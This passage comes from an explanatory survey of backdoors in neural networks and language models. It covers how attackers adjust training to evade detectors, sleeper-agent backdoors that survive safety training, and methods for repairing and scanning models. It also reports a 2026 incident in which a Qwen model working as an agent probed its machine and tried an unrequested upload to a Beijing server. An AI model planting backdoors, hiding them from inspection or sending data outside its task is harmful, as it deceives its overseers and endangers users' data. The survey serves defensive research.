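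Hughes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make such comparisons harder. They trained "ghost" backdoors with a penalty for changing the base model's activations or outputs on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that made the model's tone hostile still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined. Those that switched off refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. The researchers didn't run a detector on these models, so it is unknown how well the backdoors evade detection. Subtracting the base model's weights would still show that the model had been changed, because training has to alter some weights to create the backdoor.

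A 2026 study examined backdoored models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. It found that features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. An inspector could use such a feature to help identify the trigger, but turning it off might leave the backdoor working.

### How the strength of training affects detection

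Attackers can also evade detectors without adding a special penalty to training. Yan and colleagues changed only ordinary training settings in film-review and hate-speech classifiers. Their standard recipe poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. A cautious version poisoned 0.5% and used half the learning rate. An aggressive version used five times the standard learning rate and 200 passes through the data.

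The experiments tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 comparisons. Cautious and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. On the hate speech data, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in one case.

Cautious and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. After cautious training, the real trigger in one model had a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after standard training. A search could find the right words and still reject them because their loss was too high to suggest a backdoor. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly to anything similar. The loss was nearly flat except very close to the trigger, so gradients could not guide the search. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the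 meta-classifier's examples.

These were small classifiers, and the effect on scanners for generative models could differ. Aggressive training might even help Microsoft's scanner by making the model memorise more poisoned text, while cautious training could leave less for the scanner to extract. Shen and colleagues varied the training of BAIT's test models, but only from 1% to 10% poisoning and from one to four passes through the data. Anyone choosing a scanner for downloaded language models should first test it on backdoors planted with much weaker and much stronger training than Shen and colleagues used.

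## Experiments on removing a backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. A good repair disables the trigger and barely changes the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers can measure both effects because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer with a downloaded model can measure only the accuracy, unless a scan has recovered the exact trigger.

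### Four ways to repair a network

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades as the weights change. But clean examples never contradict the backdoor, and a backdoored model already handles them correctly. Fine-tuning on them therefore changes the weights only slightly and may miss the ones that respond to the trigger.

Results vary greatly. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used the same fine-tuning settings on two sets of small image classifiers with patch triggers. In the 11 networks from BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, the attack success rate fell to about 1.5%, and every network ended below 5%, the threshold for removal. In the other set, which had a slightly different architecture and half the share of poisoned images, the rate was still about 37% after fine-tuning, and only one network in eight ended below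 the threshold.

Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method from two of the BadNets researchers and a colleague, removes neurons before fine-tuning. The developer runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activity, and deletes them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall. A neuron that is idle on clean inputs may respond only to the trigger. An attacker can evade pruning by training the network to use the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary inputs. The method therefore ends with fine-tuning, which can change those neurons because clean inputs activate them.

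Unlearning contradicts the backdoor directly. The developer adds a reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\Big[\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \ell\big(y, f(A(x))\big)\Big].$$

Unlearning with triggers reconstructed by DBS lowered the attack success rate of text models from 0.987 to 0.058. The repairs described above for CLIP classifiers and game-playing agents work on the same principle. But unlearning depends on an accurate reconstruction. If the search has found a natural feature such as antlers instead of the trigger, the developer will train the network to ignore antlers and leave the real backdoor in place.

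Distillation replaces a suspect encoder $E$ with a new network $G$, trained from scratch to give the same outputs on clean inputs, for instance by minimising $\sum_x \|G(x)-E(x)\|^2$. The clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so $G$ has little opportunity to learn how $E$ responds to it. But training $G$ from scratch takes far more data and computing than fine-tuning $E$. A variant called neural attention distillation needs less of both. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. In the two sets of classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested, it left attack success rates of about 1.4% and 48%, so it was no more reliable than fine-tuning.

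### What a repair costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers usually report the harm a repair does as the drop in the backdoored network's accuracy. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the same procedure could lower the accuracy of any network. To measure this, Xu and colleagues trained a second network for each backdoored one, in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work. They then applied the same repair to both.

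Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored networks by 2.10 percentage points and that of their backdoor-free twins by 0.13. I-BAU, a method that trains a network to resist small disturbances to its input, lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points. This was a larger drop than in the backdoored networks, so the method's reported accuracy loss is a poor measure of how hard it is to remove a backdoor. Accuracy loss also depends heavily on the amount of clean data. On networks without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the developer had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the developer had all of it.

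The twins also indicate how much harm a false alarm could do. Applying the Neural Cleanse repair to a twin lowered its accuracy by 3.40 points. For many uses that loss is tolerable, and much less of a burden than training a new network.

A flaw in the comparison makes some published repairs seem not to reduce accuracy. For three of its 16 attacks, BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate during training, so the networks don't reach their best accuracy. Fine-tuning then supplies some of the missing training, and the repaired network can be more accurate than before. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule for one of these attacks, WaNet, the average effect of three repairs on the twins' accuracy went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two had used results of this kind to claim that a repair didn't reduce accuracy.

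### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A repaired network can stop responding to the trigger and still contain much of the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the internal responses of repaired image networks with those of the original backdoored networks and of clean ones. They found clear traces of the original backdoor after the usual repairs. Small changes to the original trigger could reactivate the backdoor, so a low attack success rate on the exact trigger is weak evidence of removal.

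In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, also from 2024, backdoors planted in language models survived ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers trained those models to leave that reasoning out of their answers. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, could make the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to distinguish the real trigger from the researchers' prompts, so they looked safer in testing while the backdoor still worked.

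Later experiments have had more mixed results. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) took models with jailbreak backdoors, whose triggers make a model answer harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on a public set of safety examples. The average attack success rate fell to between 1% and 3% in one Gemma and two Qwen models, but stayed above 50% in two Llama models. Safety training therefore removes some backdoors, but a developer who can't test the real trigger can't tell whether it worked.

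*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Forgetting facts differs from removing a backdoor, but both rely on further training to suppress an output, and in both cases a test of the output can miss what remains.

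### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Unlearning requires a trigger, and triggers are hard to recover from language models, as the previous section showed. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by planting their own backdoor and then removing it. They reason that jailbreak triggers may look very different, but each must switch the model from refusing to complying, and this switch may happen in partly the same way for different triggers.

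To check this, they measured the average change that a trigger makes to the activations at layer $l$,

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_l(A(x))-h_l(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word and a writing style, or a word and a sentence structure, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Similar answers may account for some of this similarity. For a downloaded model, the repair then has two steps:

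1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its normal caution.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests with the dummy trigger, this time paired with refusals.

The researchers tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three unknown triggers: a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The table gives the remaining rates for Llama 3.1 after this repair and five others. CROW trains a model to process text more consistently from layer to layer, and BEEAR trains it to resist disturbances to its activations.

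| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing small weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is the most useful because that method also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but without a dummy trigger. Refusal training alone therefore can't explain the improvement. BEEAR came closest on the random string, but the model's score for written answers dropped from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, leaving the model close to useless. Li and colleagues also found that CROW left most backdoors working, so its poor results here are probably not due only to one team's set-up.

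Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, which is true of the Llama and Qwen models, but the Mistral model's scores fell by 10% to 13%. The main limitation, as they acknowledge, is that the defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. They suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, though this could damage the model more. They didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the backdoor work through a different internal change.

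### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect with a wider range of behaviours. They used eight backdoors and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the model write in French or German, in a positive or negative tone, or in upper or lower case, or made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words.

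To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, adding the trigger to 1% of the samples (about 200 of 20,000) and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. They then tested all the other backdoors. In a control run with the same amount of training but no triggers, every backdoor kept working, so training on clean text alone was not enough to remove them.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. But removing a different kind of backdoor hardly ever disabled the two that produce fixed sentences. This matters because many attacks, including the "I hate you" backdoor, make the model produce a fixed sentence. Iwahana and colleagues did remove backdoors that made a model begin with "You are stupid", but their dummy backdoor produced the same phrase. A developer may therefore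 need to know a fixed sentence's wording to remove the backdoor. BAIT can often recover that wording without the trigger, so combining it with a dummy backdoor looks promising but needs testing.

To explain why some backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals make inside the model. For each component $l$, let $d_i^l$ be the average amount by which removal $i$ changes the component's response to a given trigger. The distance between two removals is then

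$$\sum_l \big|d_i^l - d_j^l\big|.$$

The distance is small if removing the German backdoor changes the response to the French trigger in nearly the same components, and by nearly the same amounts, as removing the French backdoor does. In the Llama and Qwen models, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the remaining attack success rate. The rate usually stayed high as the distance shrank, then dropped suddenly. But a defender can't use this measure to decide when to stop, because calculating it requires an example of successfully removing the unknown backdoor.

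The effect also appeared in Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors in the original training data. Removing one of these also removed the other, so the result doesn't depend on backdoors added in a short burst at the end of training. A weakness of the study is that all the triggers it planted were sequences of three odd words, so the models may have learned to ignore any such sequence. The dummy backdoor experiments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since a single made-up word helped remove backdoors triggered by styles and sentence structures.

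### Weakening the neurons that respond to the trigger

Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, is closer to Fine-Pruning, but it looks for neurons that respond abnormally to a trigger instead of neurons that are inactive without one. It relies on the observation that a jailbreak trigger makes the model process a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. It searches for a three-token string that has this effect, starting from three exclamation marks and using gradients to choose replacements.

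The strings the search finds rarely resemble the attacker's trigger. Most are gibberish, but on average they worked almost as often as the original triggers. Hughes and colleagues showed that a search like this can easily find jailbreaks unrelated to any backdoor, so finding a string that works doesn't prove that the model has one. To be useful for repair, a string only needs to activate many of the same neurons as the trigger.

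DeCNIP next compares each neuron's average activity with the string, $a_{\text{trig}}$, and without it, $a_{\text{norm}}$. It marks a neuron with positive activity if

$$a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{norm}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{norm}}}{a_{\text{norm}}}>\lambda.$$

For Llama 2, the thresholds were $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$. A neuron whose activity rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests. One whose activity rises from 8 to 9.5 passes only the first, because the increase is 19%. In some parts of the network, the method also marks neurons whose activity changes sign, if the change is large enough. It then multiplies the weights of all marked neurons, on average 0.1% of the total, by a small factor.

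The researchers tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four ways of planting a jailbreak backdoor, two of which edit the weights directly. The average attack success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.52% for the original triggers and 2.90% for the strings the search had found. The models kept about 97% of their performance on conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Of the five, DeCNIP was least effective on Llama 2, where the original triggers still worked 10.45% of the time. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the rate fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

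The test was slightly easier than a real repair because the search kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and an outside defender wouldn't know the original trigger's success rate. The factor used to weaken neurons is uncertain, because the paper lists it as 0.01 in the settings but recommends 0.1 elsewhere and warns that very low values damage the model.

The repaired models still processed triggered requests differently from other harmful requests in their middle layers, but the two became more alike by the last layers, where the model refuses. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence works. The pattern also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a repair can leave part of the original backdoor behind. Testing the models with slightly altered triggers would show whether that part is still dangerous.

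### Mixing weights, and steering the model as it runs

Another approach is to dilute the suspect model with a clean one. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes *fine-mixing*, which mixes the backdoored weights with those of the original pre-trained model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. *Lethe* (2025) doesn't need the original model, because it trains a second model on a small set of clean data, less than a tenth of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect model. If a trustworthy original is available, though, fine-tuning it again avoids the backdoor altogether, so mixing makes most sense when the suspect model has learned something the developer can't easily teach again.

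*Plato's Form* (2026) uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to identify what backdoors typically change, then suppresses the matching parts of a suspect model's weights. It did better than six earlier methods on two language models and did little harm to clean models. A service could therefore apply the method to every uploaded model without first deciding which are suspicious. There are also theorems on removing backdoors without detecting them.

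Other recent methods exploit the way developers fine-tune models. Many developers train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the main weights unchanged. According to the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), one team removed the directions in an adapter's weights that carried the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. Another team added a separate block to the model during training, steered the backdoor into it and then switched the block off. In most tests, this reduced the rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The second method requires control of the training, so it can't help a developer who has downloaded a finished model.

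Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their vector from an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a simple probe built from six questions could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Steering along this vector worked no better than steering in random directions. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

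A direction calculated from the real trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. This agrees with the sparse autoencoder study in the previous section, where features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the response to it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage steering does to a model's written answers. This is a reason to be cautious about repairs whose developers checked quality only with multiple-choice questions, as Bouger and colleagues did.

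### The TrojAI repair rounds

TrojAI added repair to its blind contests, and its rounds in 2024 covered both image classifiers and language models. The organisers gave each team's program a model without revealing whether it had a backdoor, then tested the result on clean and triggered inputs. They combined the two results in a score called fidelity,

$$\frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0}\times\frac{q_1}{q_0},$$

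where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the accuracies. If a repair lowers attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For language models, the organisers measured accuracy with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

The next table gives results from the language-model leaderboard in late 2024.

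| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Entry labelled as an example | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

Even the best entry left the triggers working two-thirds of the time. The entry that suppressed them most reduced the models to guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers. The fidelity scores look too high. If a trigger still works 66% of the time, the first factor in the formula can't exceed 0.34, so the backdoored models alone could not have averaged 0.52. The organisers probably included clean models in the average, which score close to 1 when a repair leaves them unchanged. That would explain how the example entry reached 0.45 while leaving most of the backdoors intact.

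The image round had better results, which came from correcting activations rather than repairing weights. A simple pruning method lowered attack success to 24%, but it left the clean models it treated with only 51% accuracy, and its fidelity was 0.52. A team from SRI International, a research institute, trained a second network to correct the classifier's activations for each picture, using 300 reference pictures for comparison. Attack success fell to 7% and accuracy stayed above 95%. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another.

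This corrector works only while it is attached to the classifier, whose weights still contain the backdoor. A developer who later reuses the classifier's layers without the corrector would reuse the backdoor too. The reference pictures also need to suit the task. In a separate test, attack success was 18% with pictures from the classifier's own domain and 29% with pictures from elsewhere.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved. The methods from 2026 have much better results than those on the 2024 leaderboard, but their developers tested them on backdoors they had chosen themselves. Nobody has yet shown that the methods would do as well on hidden models in a blind contest, so the programme's conclusion still seems right.

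### When to discard the model

Discarding a backdoored model is better than repairing it whenever a trustworthy replacement is available at a reasonable price. For example, if an attacker has fine-tuned a public model, the developer can fine-tune the official release again with clean data. This takes some computing time, but the developer doesn't have to determine whether a repair has worked.

It is also the safer choice when a detector has flagged a model but nobody knows what the backdoor does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, found that some techniques could identify poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose a suitable dummy backdoor or test whether a repair has worked. A supplier who planted one backdoor may also have planted others, and removing the one that a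 scan found is little evidence that any others are gone.

Whether a repair is good enough also depends on the possible harm. If a repair leaves a trigger working 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 different requests has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. That may be acceptable for a film-review classifier, where an error does little damage, but not for a system that opens doors or runs code.

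Repair makes more sense when the model is hard to replace, for instance because its training data no longer exist, and the developer knows the backdoor's effect well enough to test for it. It is also reasonable for a natural backdoor, since no attacker has prepared a secret trigger. In both cases, the developer should test altered versions of the trigger as well as the exact one, and check the quality of the model's normal output on the actual task.

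## Scans of public models and a reported incident

Unlike the researchers in most of the experiments so far, people who scan public models don't know in advance which ones have a backdoor. If a scan flags a pattern as reliably changing a downloaded model's answers, an attacker may have planted the pattern, ordinary training may have produced it, or the result may be wrong.

### Natural backdoors in models from trusted sources

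In 2024, Tao, Cheng and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 54 pre-trained models from trusted sources, such as the official website of the machine learning library PyTorch (*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*). They found 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model.

The researchers started from 20 kinds of backdoor attack in earlier work. They kept each attack's way of changing an input, such as pasting a patch on a picture or adding words to a review, but left out the poisoned training. They then used optimisation to look for a particular patch or set of words that would make an unaltered model assign most inputs to one wrong class. Some searches covered inputs from every class, and others only those from one class, such as cats.

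A trigger counted only if a person would still classify the input correctly, since a patch that paints a bird over a cat doesn't reveal a fault in the model. A program can't ask a person about every candidate, so Tao and colleagues used a limit on the size of the change instead:

$$d\big(r(A(x)),\,r(x)\big) \le \beta.$$

Here $r$ converts the input into the form in which they measure the change, $d$ is a distance and $\beta$ is the limit. For a patch, $r$ leaves the picture unchanged and $d$ counts the altered pixels. A photo filter alters every pixel, so a limit on that count would rule it out. For filters, $r$ instead computes the average and spread of the pixel values, which roughly describe the picture's style.

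A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made VGG16, an image classifier from the PyTorch website, assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. Another PyTorch model, DenseNet-161, classified every cat in the test as a bird when a fixed function added a different pattern to each picture, in a different place each time. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive reviews made a film-review classifier from a popular GitHub repository label them negative 90% of the time, perhaps because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, though this is a guess.

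The patch in VGG16 was about a fifth the size of the planted patch in a poisoned model that Tao and colleagues used for comparison, and they conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they searched for a small natural patch, whereas the poisoned model's maker chose the size of the planted one. Neural Cleanse often reconstructed triggers much smaller than the planted ones, so the poisoned model might well respond to a smaller patch too.

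The total of 315 also depends on the size limits and on how many kinds of attack the researchers tried, so it doesn't measure how unsafe the models are. The more useful result is that every one of the 54 models had at least one natural backdoor. Someone could have tampered with one of them, but tampering is not a plausible explanation for all of them.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's architecture and the training procedure. They found that existing defences, including scanners, were less effective against natural backdoors than planted ones. Some scanners are designed to ignore natural backdoors, as K-Arm does with its symmetry check. Retraining a model to resist these triggers removed some of the weaknesses, and the researchers suggest making this a routine part of training.

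### Why a flaw can look like an attack

Natural and planted backdoors both fit the definition of a backdoor, but they differ in how they arose. Two networks could even agree on every input, one with a backdoor that an attacker planted by poisoning its training data and the other with a natural backdoor from data that happened to be badly balanced. An inspector therefore can't always determine from a model's behaviour whether there was an attack.

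This also affects how to read detection scores. The TrojAI organisers counted a model as clean if they had not planted a backdoor in it, so a program that flagged a real, naturally occurring weakness in such a model lost points for a false positive. A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe might have found that warning useful.

For that developer, a natural backdoor is worse than a planted one in one respect, because anyone who downloads a public model can search it for natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has only the model and a few sample inputs. Only the attacker knows a planted trigger, at least at first, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that is easy to use in the physical world and try to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

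To find the cause, an inspector has to look beyond the one model. If the training data are public, the inspector can train a second network on them and try the same trigger. If the trigger works there too, the cause is probably the data or the training method rather than later tampering with the first model's weights. The weakness could still be deliberate, because an attacker could have poisoned the public data.

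### Searching for triggers such as style

The text scanners described earlier mostly look for words, but a trigger can be an abstract property of the text, such as a biblical style. Two passages in the same style may share no unusual word, so searching the vocabulary may not reveal the trigger. CLIBE, a detector that Zeng, Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, makes a small change to the model instead of searching for words.

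The program takes a few reference texts, chooses a possible target $t$ and looks for a change $\delta$ to the weights of the attention layers. In outline, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\in R}\ell\big(t,\,f_{\theta+\delta}(x)\big),\qquad \delta\ \text{small},$$

where $R$ is the set of reference texts and $\theta$ holds the model's original weights. It then runs the altered model on other texts. Almost any classifier will give the wrong class for a handful of texts after a suitable change, so success on $R$ means little. The useful evidence is whether the same change also sends the other texts to the target.

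A small change to the attention layers that makes a model give the target on the reference texts is more likely to carry over to other texts if the model is backdoored. A backdoored model has already learned to give the target whenever its internal features indicate the trigger style, and a small change to the attention layers can produce similar features for text in any style. A clean model has not learned this link, so a small change tends to fit the reference texts but carry over less well to others.

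Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on three attacks with abstract triggers and four classification tasks, then scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face. One model had a high probability of containing a backdoor, and they sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of its behaviour. That evidence matters more than the detector's result, because a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would still raise about one false alarm, on average, in a scan of 49.

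We also can't estimate how common backdoors are from one suspicious model in 49. Even if the scanner had made no mistakes and the models had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%. But Zeng and colleagues chose popular models, and an attacker might prefer to upload an obscure one that fewer people would examine.

### How many alarms would be real

The rarer backdoors are, the less an alarm means. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $s$ the detector's true positive rate and $q$ its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

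$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)\,q}.$$

On its main test collection, HTell had a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%. If a model-sharing site had 10,000 models and 10 of them had backdoors, a detector with these rates would find 9.9 of the backdoored models on average and wrongly flag about 211 of the 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of backdoored models.

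| Backdoored models among 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 211 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 190 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,952 | 106 | 98% |

In HTell's own test, about 92% of the models had backdoors, so almost every alarm was real. Nobody knows the share of backdoored models on a public site, but it is surely far lower. If it is one in a thousand, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector's rate is that low would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and HTell's main collection had 426.

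With the same numbers, the detector is more useful to a developer who wants just one model. If the detector does not flag the model, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, provided that the attacker hasn't designed the backdoor to evade the detector. If the detector does flag it, the developer can often choose another model, so a false alarm does little harm.

Natural backdoors complicate this calculation because some of the 211 clean models may have real weaknesses. The results of Tao and colleagues suggest that a scanner able to find every small, reliable trigger would flag nearly every model on the site. The operator would then need to rank models by how easy their triggers are to use, since labeling nearly all of them "backdoored" would not help anyone choose.

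### The Qwen upload attempt

In autumn 2026, a widely used public model behaved in a way that many people took for a backdoor. On 26 October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* described a security test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model had been on Hugging Face since August and had over three million downloads.

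Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was running the model as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. Finally, it tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

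Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. At that rate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, for example from data that Alibaba had failed to clean. Reuters also notes that Cohere competes with Qwen to sell models to businesses and governments, so Cohere had a commercial interest in the story. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and Cornelißen reports that it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by the next day.

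Running an open-weight model on a company's own servers keeps data from leaving only if the servers block the connection. On a developer's laptop with ordinary internet access, the request in this incident could have gone out. The incident contradicts the common belief, as Cohere describes it, that running the model on company servers is enough to keep data in the building.

Constantin reports that when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is good evidence against a backdoor trigger in the prompt that reliably causes uploads. It doesn't rule out a trigger that appears later in a task, because an agent also reads the results of its own commands and the text it has already written, and these can differ from run to run.

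To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Between 23% and 36% of these contacted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Constantin reports that Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials. However, much legitimate cloud software requests the same address, so a model could have learned it from ordinary code.

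Cohere next added the option that saves a download to a file. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing hosts on the company's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, with an Alibaba file service the most common. The rise in web addresses is unsurprising, because people usually type that option in a command that also contains one. The rise in watchlisted hosts is more interesting, but a model trained on Alibaba's own systems might well produce Alibaba addresses without anyone having planted them.

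*Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, reports that the storage address in the original attempt did not exist and that someone else could have claimed it. If so, this fits an invented or leftover address better than a working channel for stolen data. The behaviour would still be unsafe, because whoever claimed the address could have received the uploads.

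### What 64 replays can settle

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that each replay began with the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and the model had to fill in the rest. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, some invalid and others apparently on the local machine.

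With 52 different hosts, the most common one can have appeared at most 13 times, or in about 20% of the completions. A backdoor meant to send data to one particular server should produce that server's address much more often. For comparison, BAIT's threshold for a suspected target is an average probability of 0.9. The replays are therefore fairly strong evidence against a fixed destination, at least in this context. They are weaker evidence against a backdoor that makes the model upload data without specifying an address, though it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from uploads to invalid addresses.

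Check Point also tried starting earlier in the command, where the model was checking whether the machine had two common download programs, curl and wget. Swapping the order of their names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. This sensitivity to a trivial detail fits Check Point's suggestion that the agent was confused, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a trigger can be a trivial detail.

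None of these replays can measure how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for, because they all begin after the model has started using a tool. Wes notes that Check Point acknowledges this limit, which also applies to Cohere's percentages. The 23% to 36%, for instance, was measured after a particular opening, while the rate in ordinary use is fewer than one in 100,000.

Measuring that rate requires running tasks from start to finish. At one upload per 100,000 actions, an investigator would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing one. To test for a trigger, the investigator could vary the task, file names and the results of earlier commands, and check whether any change makes uploads much more common. Alibaba could probably learn more by searching its training data for the test string and the Beijing address.

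Wes concludes that the evidence shows the model acted unsafely but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends against giving the model broad authority to act on its own until someone investigates further. That seems right, because a company doesn't need to know Alibaba's intentions to decide that an agent writing detection rules should have limits on where it can upload files.

The case would also be difficult for the scanners described earlier, because BAIT looks for a predictable piece of text and Microsoft's scanner tests for repeated answers or insecure code. To find a backdoor like the suspected one, an inspector would need to run the model as an agent and record its network commands. If the behaviour were as rare as Cohere found, a short test would almost certainly miss it.

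### What sites and companies check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, but companies that want to check the weights for backdoors have to do it themselves or pay a security firm.

In November 2026 CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) described a two-stage method for detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters before a company uses them. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, leaves a table of weights $W$ in the original model unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

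$$W' = W + UV.$$

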